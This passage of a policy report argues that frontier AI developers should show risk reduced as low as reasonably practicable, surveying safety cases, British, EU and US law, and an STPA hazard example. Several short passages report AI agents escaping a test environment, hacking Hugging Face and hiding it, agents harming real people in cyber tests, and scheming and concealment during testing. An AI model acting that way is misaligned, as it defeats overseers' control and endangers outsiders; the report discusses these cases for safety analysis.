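1. The model learns about these weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove the knowledge completely because there is so much data.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so more safeguards may be necessary.
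3. The developer adds "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. This reduces the remaining risk.
4. The person responsible for the risk may then accept a side effect of the human feedback, which is that the model flatters its users more.

This format is useful because it puts the measures in order and shows what each one leaves unsolved, but the example would fail as an ALARP demonstration. It leaves out data filtering because filtering cannot be complete, yet a partial filter might be cheap and remove much of the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites emerging evidence that developers may be able to keep a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects. It also lists the drawbacks of filtering, including cost, errors and damage to the rest of the dataset. An ALARP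 demonstration would weigh these drawbacks against the risk removed.

The example also stops after the third step, with no explanation of why a fourth safeguard would be unreasonable. At the end, somebody accepts the risk of flattery, but the risk that the model might still help someone build a weapon is more serious. Feakins and colleagues offer the example only as a basic illustration, but a developer who copied it would leave the same gaps.

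Developers have a good reply to the main charge: nobody can design a frontier model the way engineers design an engine. Developers train a model and then find out what it can do. Ibrahim Habli, one of the York critics, has acknowledged this difficulty elsewhere. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes designing frontier models for safety as "perhaps one of the hardest objectives to achieve", given how developers build them.

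The criticism is also now partly out of date. In September 2026, about six months after Feakins and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI published its guidelines for training, which cover decisions made long before deployment. But these guidelines do not require a list of rejected precautions, and neither does the model argument that the York researchers propose. The top goal of that argument is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", supported by evidence about controls during development, deployment and use. A developer could meet that goal and still leave out a cheap precaution.

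### Asking what risk is left

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are much more pessimistic. They think that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's understanding will most likely cause a disaster. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they review safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They wrote the paper for a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but speak only for themselves.

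They want such a policy to cover, among other things, how much risk remains "after all available mitigations are applied". They found that none of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or gave a plan for estimating it.

Taken literally, their question is stricter than ALARP, because they assume the developer has applied every available measure, whatever the cost. But their proposed decision rule is looser than ALARP. They would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, so a company that expected enormous benefits could pass without taking a precaution that cost almost nothing.

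Collman and colleagues' discussion of persuasion shows that they want better-supported threshold arguments. Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive models in its March 2025 policy because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood". The critics object that a lack of understanding is no reason to leave out a danger. They would accept a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion was below some percentage, which would be a better argument than Anthropic offered. To show ALARP, Anthropic would also have to consider whether some inexpensive restriction could reduce the risk further.

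Collman and colleagues come closer to ALARP in describing the petroleum industry, where a known risk has either a plan to reduce it or explicit sign-off from management. An AI company could adopt this rule without solving any research problem. The rule would create a record of who accepted each risk, but to show ALARP the company would also have to explain why it had not reduced the risk further.

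Developers can reply that any number they published would be a guess. Collman and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that publishing a guess lets other people find its mistakes. The developers' stronger objection is that a number can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision if people use them inappropriately. Anthropic now publishes an overall rating of misalignment risk in words, such as "low", which avoids false precision but makes it hard to work out how much a further measure would be worth.

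### Proportion and established practice

Habli and colleagues want developers to place arguments about an AI model inside a larger argument about the system that uses it and the people it affects. They criticise the shift in frontier safety work away from the context in which people will use a model and towards what the model can do in general. They call for a "proportionate approach to risk reduction" and a fair distribution of "tolerable residual risk" among everyone affected.

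This sounds like ALARP, but they do not name it in the main text of their paper, and they mean something broader by proportion. They are concerned with trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy or fairness, and with whether the people who bear the risks also receive the benefits. They also approve of Anthropic's promise of "safeguards that scale with potential risks". A company can keep that promise by assigning stronger safeguards to more dangerous models, without asking whether one more safeguard would be worth its cost.

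One of their examples is an AI system that researchers trained to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 35% of cases, it recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Such a change can seriously harm a patient, and clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the researchers altered the information the system received and retrained it with a penalty for large changes, it recommended them in 8% of cases.

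The researchers had found a further measure and tested how much it reduced dangerous behaviour. If 8% were below the hospital's limit, a threshold argument could end there. To demonstrate ALARP, they would also have to say whether a heavier penalty could bring the system closer to the clinicians' 3%, and whether it would make the treatment worse in other ways.

A frontier developer could fairly object that this was an easy case. The sepsis system had one task, a known hazard and a record of what clinicians did, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, some of which the developer will not know about. Habli and colleagues concede that some capabilities, such as hiding bad behaviour during tests, are a concern wherever people use the model, which accepts part of the objection.

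Ziosi and colleagues' survey of risk management draws the clearest contrast between frontier AI and older industries. They describe ALARP as an established way to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but observe that frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. They also note that developers in safety-critical fields often have to show, before deployment, that they cannot reasonably reduce the risk further.

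But the survey does not present this contrast as a criticism. Its open problems for acceptance criteria include how to tie them to real harms and how to get companies to apply them consistently. Its open problems for deployment decisions include when safety cases are appropriate at all. Neither list includes the lack of an ALARP demonstration, and the survey deliberately proposes no solutions.

The survey also includes an example that could be used to defend thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Arguing that risk is below a limit is therefore accepted practice in an industry with a strong safety record. Unlike the AI limits, however, the aviation limit applies to the chance of an accident rather than to a capability, and a regulator chose it.

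Developers could also ask for proof that more paperwork would improve safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. Adding an ALARP demonstration would not remove that doubt. The demonstration might still be worth doing if the search for further measures led a company to one it had missed. Anthropic, for example, could have discovered this way that filters were off on its contractor platforms.

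### Why the comparison is missing

The critics describe what is missing in more detail than they explain why it is missing. Collman and colleagues blame competition for the gaps they found. Five other explanations are plausible. Published sources support many of the facts behind these five, but it is an inference that those facts led developers to leave out the comparison.

The simplest reason is that companies had already built their safety policies around capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a June 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, supported this approach. It explained ALARP as a band between two risk thresholds and reported criticisms of it, but recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. It is easier to test whether a model can complete a task than to estimate how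 many people it might kill.

Four months later, the same three researchers co-authored the paper by Buhl and colleagues that describes an imagined developer arguing that its system's risk is below a limit. They already knew about ALARP, so ignorance of it cannot explain why the example does not compare further measures.

A capability threshold usually determines what a developer does next. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta uses thresholds mainly as tripwires for stopping development or withholding a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to trigger particular sets of safeguards. Either way, a developer who has followed the policy has no obvious reason to look for further ways to reduce risk. The survey adds that safeguards become "harder to justify and calibrate" when a company has not tied them to a concrete accident. If a developer has never described how a harm would happen,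 it cannot easily estimate how much of that harm a safeguard would prevent.

This explains how the habit formed, but developers can use thresholds and still make the ALARP comparison. HSE has used limits and ALARP together for decades. An AI company could keep its capability thresholds and, each time a model crossed one, publish which safeguards it had considered beyond those required.

Developers probably also argue to a threshold because a model without dangerous abilities seems to need no safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists "total inability to cause a catastrophe" first among its four kinds of argument. If the inability is total, there is no catastrophic risk left to reduce, so the developer can refuse every measure against it.

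But developers can rarely show that much. Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows the least a model can do, and someone may later get it to do more. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this can happen when testers give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have. Some risk therefore remains after a model fails the tests, and a cheap precaution could still be worth taking. Developers are also becoming unable to make this argument for the strongest models, as Anthropic's September 2026 judgement about chemical and biological weapons shows.

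Developers may also leave out the comparison because they do not know how well their safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence of effectiveness as "severely limited", since many safeguards are new and some have no sustained record of real-world use. They add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and much of the harm is hard to quantify. These problems are probably a developer's best argument against having to produce a complete ALARP calculation.

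This defence is weaker against a demand for a list of rejected measures, because a developer can name them without quantifying their benefits. Developers do sometimes measure what a safeguard achieves. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used deliberative alignment to cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. These rates would let a company compare deliberative alignment with another technique that cost about the same, although nobody can convert them directly into a number of lives saved.

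Secrecy may also explain some of the silence. Disclosing exactly which attacks a company's safeguards would miss could help attackers, and disclosing what a safeguard costs may reveal something about how the company trains its models. Ziosi and colleagues report similar worries about giving outside assessors deep access to AI systems. These worries are a reason to publish less detail, but a company can still do the comparison internally.

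Another explanation is that most published frontier safety cases are research illustrations. Researchers wrote them to find out whether such a case could be made at all, so it was reasonable to begin with the size of the risk. This doesn't explain Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover real models.

The sketches may also have had more influence than their authors expected. Feakins and colleagues note that two prominent international reports on AI safety define safety cases by citing the 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then built more specialised templates on the categories Clymer and colleagues proposed. If the early papers had included a claim about further measures, later authors might well have copied it too.

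### Competition

Collman and colleagues suspect that the gaps in company policies are no accident. They argue that an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether frontier AI companies should exist, so companies are under pressure to avoid making one.

An ALARP demonstration could be even more awkward to publish than an estimate of total risk, though this is an inference that Collman and colleagues do not make. It would list measures that could have made the model safer but that the company chose not to take. After an accident, lawyers and journalists would read that list first. A company that expects its rivals to publish nothing similar has an obvious reason not to publish its own.

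Competition can also make a safeguard look less valuable than it is. Ziosi and colleagues describe how some developers estimate "marginal risk", the risk their model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. If a rival already offers the same dangerous help, blocking it seems to achieve little. But if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising while each new model appears to add almost nothing, a pattern the survey compares to the boiling frog.

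The strongest defence of companies that carry on without a convincing safety case comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In early 2025, he estimated that if a company built an AI system better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual work within four years, the chance that it would make a "high-assurance" safety case for the system was less than 20%. By high assurance he meant something like showing that the company's total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime was below 0.25%.

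Greenblatt argues this partly because scheming is very hard to rule out. Even if unusually favorable evidence brought the probability of scheming down to 3%, the company would still need to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It would also have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers. Greenblatt thinks a company that paused until it had solved these problems would probably stop being competitive. He argues that a relatively responsible company often should not pause, because it could use its own powerful models to reduce the danger from more reckless companies.

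If he is right, demanding that every company prove its risk is tiny may achieve little, because companies will fail to prove it and continue anyway. This is a stronger argument against relying on thresholds than against comparing further measures, since a company that knowingly runs a large risk gains more from each additional safeguard than one whose risk is already negligible. Greenblatt estimated about a three in four chance that a company could feasibly use control measures, which limit the damage a scheming model can do, to justify a fourfold lower estimate of risk while staying competitive. A fourfold improvement would not be enough for the high-assurance case, but a company applying ALARP would still have to make that improvement unless the cost was grossly disproportionate.

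Competition also doesn't explain why a company would leave out a cheap measure. OpenAI's additional monitoring and Anthropic's wider cybersecurity filters show that both companies can compete while taking some precautions that their customers would not notice or might dislike. Greenblatt himself sees more value in risk analysis that helps developers choose between safety techniques than in tests whose results would not change what anyone does.

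## Which laws and codes require further risk reduction

No law or code clearly requires a frontier developer to keep reducing catastrophic risk once it has met a threshold. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 contains such a duty, but how far the Act covers AI developers is unsettled. Newer rules for frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York mostly let developers decide what risk is acceptable, or require them to publish and follow their own safety policies.

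An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a model's risk is already below the relevant limit, and a further safeguard would cost £3 million a year and prevent harm worth £1 million a year. Whether the developer has to add it depends on the kind of duty:

- **Threshold:** the developer can refuse, because the risk is already below the limit.
- **Duty of reasonable care:** the developer can probably refuse, because the safeguard costs three times what it saves, although courts rarely do the sum so literally.
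- **Duty to disclose:** the developer can refuse if it publishes what the law requires.
- **Duty to reduce further:** under the British test, the developer must add the safeguard unless a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. With a disproportion factor of 10, it is not.

### What the 1974 Act could cover

Section 3 of the Act requires every employer to run its business so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose people who do not work for it to risks to their health or safety. The duty extends beyond factories and machinery. In 2007, a jury convicted the Office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under section 3 over how the police had planned and run an operation in which officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

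On the same reading, an AI developer's business would include training a model, testing it, using it internally and selling access to it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. If agents escaped from a British laboratory in the same way and got into a hospital's systems, they could put patients at risk. To defend itself under section 3, the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more to contain them.

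Section 6 applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when people use it at work, and do the testing this requires. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, eliminate or minimise them. A developer that did this research properly and recorded its decisions would have much of what an ALARP demonstration needs.

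In 2018, the government told the House of Lords that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software". The question was about software that controls physical things in the workplace, designs articles for use there or supports human decisions. The government did not distinguish between these uses in its answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, and left designers and suppliers to develop tests that are "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe".

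Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation that helped draft the question, told a parliamentary inquiry that this fact had "languished in obscurity". It wanted the Act to be the baseline for regulating AI, partly to stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by claiming their technology was special.

HSE also holds that the Act applies whatever technology an employer uses. Its published approach to AI requires a risk assessment for any use that affects health and safety at work, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. However, HSE describes its role mainly as regulating AI in workplaces and in the supply of workplace equipment. That covers a hospital that uses a model to schedule its nurses, but it may not cover the company that trained the model.

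### What is unsettled

It is uncertain whether a model counts as an article under the 1974 Act. The Act defines an article for use at work as "plant" designed wholly or partly for people to use at work, or a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A warehouse robot with a model inside it fits this definition easily, but a chatbot that office workers open in a browser is harder to fit because it is not a physical object. The government's 2018 answer supports a broad reading but does not bind a court. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), one Court of Appeal judge thought that a disk carrying a program counted as goods but that the program by itself did not. That was a contract case, so it does not settle the meaning of "article" in the 1974 Act.

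Most frontier developers are also abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". For ordinary machinery made abroad, section 6 places duties on the importer. But if a British company sends questions to a model in an American data centre, it is unclear whether anyone has imported anything. A British firm that builds a product on the model could be a supplier, but duties under section 6 extend only to matters within a person's control, and that firm cannot change how the developer trained the model.

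The other difficulty is harm outside work. Section 6 covers safety when people use an article at work, so it has little application to a model that someone misuses at home. Section 3 protects the public more broadly, but only from risks to health or safety, which leaves out financial loss and stolen data. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the risk to health would be clear, but the direct cause would be another person's crime. A court would have to decide whether the developer had exposed the public to that risk by the way it ran its business.

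### Compensation after an accident

Breaking these general duties is a crime, but the Act does not let injured people sue over a breach. They would usually have to sue for negligence instead, and show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, has published a legal statement on how this might work for AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's view is that people who develop or use AI will usually be liable only if they were negligent. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for physical harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The Act again raises the question of what counts as a product.

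Summaries by two law firms suggest that a foundation model developer, a company that trains a general-purpose model for others to build on, may be hard to sue. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that such developers are "unlikely to owe a duty" for at least some of the harm that results from their models. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* adds that how far a duty of care extends along the supply chain depends heavily on the facts of the case.

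A developer might still have to contribute if someone else is liable first. Mills & Reeve cite the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses a defective AI diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution if the developer was at fault.

The threat of such claims gives developers a reason to take precautions, but it is weaker than a duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. The injured person normally has to prove negligence, whereas section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden on the accused. Negligence also requires an injury, while a company can breach the 1974 Act by creating a risk that never causes one.

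### The Commons committee's proposal

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Rough reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not introduced this legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

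Two parliamentary committees have since called for new law. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) announced a report that found existing law ill-equipped for these risks and called for an AI Bill and a single regulator. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the recommendations would require due diligence from both developers and the organisations that use their systems. Due diligence would oblige a developer to look for risks and respond to them, but not necessarily to keep reducing them until the cost of doing more became grossly disproportionate.

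The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety:

1. The government has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
2. It has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are insufficient.
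5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that a developer cannot reverse.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

Closing the first gap would change current practice, in which companies choose their own thresholds. The committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. But a developer whose risk fell below a government threshold could still leave out a cheap safeguard. Several of the other changes would make it easier to check an ALARP demonstration if the law required one. For example, an inspector with access to the model could test whether a safeguard the developer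 had rejected would have worked.

Separately from the ten gaps, the committee recommends "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", the proposal that comes closest to ALARP. This duty is one of five approaches that may all be necessary. The others are targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, making it a crime to misuse models for harm, and international cooperation.

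The committee's summary does not qualify this duty with "so far as is reasonably practicable" or any other phrase. What the duty required of developers would depend heavily on the words Parliament added. A duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm would probably not require the £3 million safeguard in the example above, but a duty to prevent harm so far as is reasonably practicable probably would. Without any qualification, a developer might be liable for any harm its model caused, even if it had taken every available precaution.

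In a letter of 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had already told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government normally replies to a Commons committee within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer when he appeared before a committee of senior MPs. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he proposed four principles:

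- People should control AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks effectively.
- AI should be a force for good, with as much benefit as possible "while closing down the risks".

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation, ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and did not commit to the new duty. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) likewise calls on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control. A developer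 could follow all four principles and still refuse a safeguard because it cost slightly more than it was worth.

### The Commission's case against the United Kingdom

European and British lawyers have already argued over what an unqualified safety duty means. In Case C-127/05, the European Commission challenged the British wording and lost. The case depended on the meaning of a 1989 directive that gave employers a duty "to ensure the safety and health of workers" in every aspect of their work.

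The Commission argued that employers were responsible for any harm to their workers' health, apart from the directive's narrow exceptions for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, and for exceptional events whose consequences nobody could have avoided even with all due care. The cost of a precaution was not among these exceptions. The directive's preamble also said that safety at work should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations".

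Britain replied that its law was consistent with the directive, because "reasonably practicable" was a hard defence to prove.

The European Court of Justice held in 2007 that the directive did not require countries to make employers liable without fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording fell short of its requirements. The court did not decide that "reasonably practicable" was the best reading of a duty to ensure safety. The case concerned employers' duties to their own workers, so it does not show how the British test would apply to an AI developer and the public.

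The same argument could arise over the committee's proposed duty to prevent harm. If Parliament did not qualify the duty, developers might argue that it required only reasonable precautions, while people who had been harmed might argue that developers were liable whatever precautions they took. Adding "so far as is reasonably practicable" would settle most of that dispute, because British courts have applied the phrase for decades.

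### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The EU did not adopt the British wording for frontier AI, and that provision does not specify how far providers must reduce these risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

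The code requires a model's systemic risks to be acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes the main provisions in a comparison of company policies. Signatories must adopt appropriate safety mitigations throughout a model's life "to ensure systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must also protect their models from theft and unauthorised access until those risks are acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

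This is a threshold, so under the code a developer must reduce risk that is too high but has no clear duty to go further once the risk is acceptable. The word "appropriate" does leave room to argue that a developer should not leave out a very cheap safeguard. Google DeepMind's policy is similar. The Institute quotes its description of a process "designed to ensure that residual risk remains at acceptable levels".

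The code is more specific about security. Signatories must say which attackers they intend to withstand and adopt measures to do so, including measures listed in an appendix for risks such as access to unreleased models and insider threats. In British terms, this list is closer to good practice, because a company starts from known precautions rather than from an estimate of total risk.

Another part of the AI Act imposes a duty much closer to ALARP, but it covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Providers of these systems must bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level and eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, this design requirement is stricter than the British test because it does not mention cost. A frontier developer does not come under this duty merely by training a powerful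 general-purpose model.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the state later settled on a narrower duty to disclose.

California's SB 53, adopted the next year, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Developers must describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply mitigations based on their assessments, but they choose the thresholds and mitigations themselves. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government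 bodies power to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information, but it also requires them to "comply with" their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to take every reasonably practicable measure, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. But a developer that makes no such promise has less to comply with, and one that has made it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

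New York's RAISE Act began with a stronger rule. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That is closest to a duty of reasonable care, because a court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable could consider whether the developer had ignored an obvious precaution. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced the prohibition with requirements modelled on California's SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

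The table classifies each rule and applies it to the invented safeguard that costs £3 million a year and prevents £1 million of harm.

| Rule | Operative words | Kind of duty | Must the developer add the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1974 Act, sections 3 and 6 | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Duty to reduce further | Yes, with a disproportion factor of 10, if the Act applies |
| UK negligence law | Reasonable care | Reasonable care | Probably not |
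| Commons committee's proposed duty | "prevent harm" | Depends on any qualification | Depends on any qualification |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks must be "acceptable" | Threshold | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | "in as far as technically feasible" | Duty to reduce further | Yes, if it is a feasible design change |
| California's SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" a published framework | Duty to disclose, and to keep published promises | Only if its framework promises this |
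| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Closest to reasonable care | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework | Duty to disclose, and to keep published promises | Only if its framework promises this |

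## Setting the scope and listing the further measures

The first half of an ALARP demonstration produces a list of further measures the developer could take to make its model safer. The developer sets the scope, identifies the hazards, checks that the risk is tolerable at all, lists the measures and compares them with good practice. It weighs costs only after these steps.

A hypothetical company in London wants to release a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software for business customers with little supervision. The agent is good enough at finding security flaws to break into other organisations' computers.

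### Step one: the scope

The company first names the duty holder, which can be awkward for a group with several legal entities. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with EU rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC for complying with California's. That division doesn't establish which entity would be responsible for an ALARP demonstration in Britain. The example has only one company, and its chief executive can stop the release.

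The scope also includes the model, with its tools and safeguards, because the same model can be much more dangerous with internet access than without it. The demonstration also needs a rule for when it expires. According to Blockport, OpenAI has to revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The coding company could use the same rule.

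The company also has to say which stage it is assessing. OpenAI divides its safeguards between research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Each stage puts different people at risk. The AI Security Institute notes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems, so a demonstration for release covers only part of what a developer is responsible for. The coding agent has finished training, but retraining it still belongs on the list of measures.

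A company can also have more than one definition of severe risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, and OpenAI says its separate *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers need to know which definition applies, because an attack that kills 40 people could meet one definition but not another.

The last part of the scope is the people at risk. For the coding agent, these include hospital patients who have never heard of it, and may include people whom the developer's own tests could harm. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed afterwards.

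### Step two: the hazards

AI companies have mostly looked for hazards by asking experts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that company safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but did not describe any systematic method in detail. Mylius proposed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that a person or program that should have kept the system safe did not do so. The analysis has four stages:

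1. The analysts list the losses that nobody would accept, and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if a controller failed to take it, took it wrongly, took it at the wrong time or kept it up for the wrong length of time.
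4. They work out how each of those failures could come about.

Mylius tried this on an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and may not be trustworthy. One of the 18 hazards was that the agent would send confidential data to outsiders. One control action was for the safety team to shut the agent down. The third stage produced four possible failures: the team doesn't shut the agent down during a leak, shuts it down when there is no leak, acts too late, or keeps it off longer than necessary.

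These failures are useful for drawing up an ALARP list. If the team might act too late, further measures include an automatic cut-off and letting night staff shut the system down without calling a manager. The two failures that involve needless shutdowns show a possible drawback of such measures, because an oversensitive cut-off would interrupt legitimate work.

An analyst can also use STPA to find gaps in an existing safeguard, such as the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms. The analyst would treat "the filter screens each request" as a control action and ask where it might not happen.

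The demonstration is seriously limited for ALARP purposes because all six losses that Mylius listed fall on the AI company: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. Mylius chose them to illustrate the method and says a full analysis may include other people's losses. A company that copied the list unchanged could do everything else correctly and still leave out harm to people outside the company, such as patients.

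STPA also covers the system around a model but not the model itself, so the coding company would still need capability tests to learn which kinds of computer its agent could break into.

The evidence that STPA finds more than an expert workshop is weak. Mylius worked through one scenario and did not compare two teams analysing the same system by different methods. The evidence that STPA takes little staff time is better. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Those incidents were failures of Google's own services, which are very different from catastrophic AI risk, but a frontier developer could easily spare two part-time engineers.

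For the coding agent, the main loss is death or harm to patients, and the hazard is that the agent gets into a hospital's systems without permission. It could do so because a customer told it to or because it went beyond an innocent task, and the company has to look for both. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, concentrates on the second ("super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most advanced AI). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set. The agencies would count the same actions as instructed if an attacker had tricked the agent into them, so a company that searched only for control incidents would miss misuse.

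### Step three: the tolerability limit

The company next checks whether the risk is below the tolerability limit. If it isn't, the company would normally have to keep adding measures, whatever they cost, or give up the release.

The British government has not defined such a limit for frontier AI, so the company has to borrow one and defend its choice. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the agent will cause a failure across many hospitals that kills 1,000 people. In a country of 70 million, the average person's risk of dying this way is about 1 in 700 million a year. That is far below HSE's one-in-a-million line, so its limits for individuals are little help. They would matter only for an accident that was far more likely or could kill a large share of the population.

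HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, 1 in 5,000 a year, fits better, and the coding company's risk is within it. But HSE set that limit for a single industrial site, and it gets no stricter as the number of deaths rises. In Buhl and colleagues' 2024 illustration, an imagined developer had to keep the risk of an event killing 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year. The coding company's risk is a thousand times that limit.

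Whether the company passes this step therefore depends on which limit it borrows, and a reviewer should ask why it chose the looser one. The example continues with HSE's figure because a regulator has at least used it.

The scope can change the result too. If the company sold five such agents with separate risks of 1 in 10,000, each would be within HSE's limit on its own, but their combined risk of about 1 in 2,000 would exceed it. The limit applies to a whole site, so an AI company should apply it to everything it runs, even if it writes a separate demonstration for each product.

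A capability threshold can't replace this limit, because it specifies when the developer should add safeguards but not how much risk is too much.

### Step four: the measures, in order of preference

Safety engineers prefer measures that depend as little as possible on someone noticing a problem in time. They first try to remove the hazard, then to replace it with something safer, then to contain the hazard, restrict access to it, monitor it and, finally, respond when something goes wrong. This order is a default, so a developer can choose a later measure over an earlier one, but it has to explain why.

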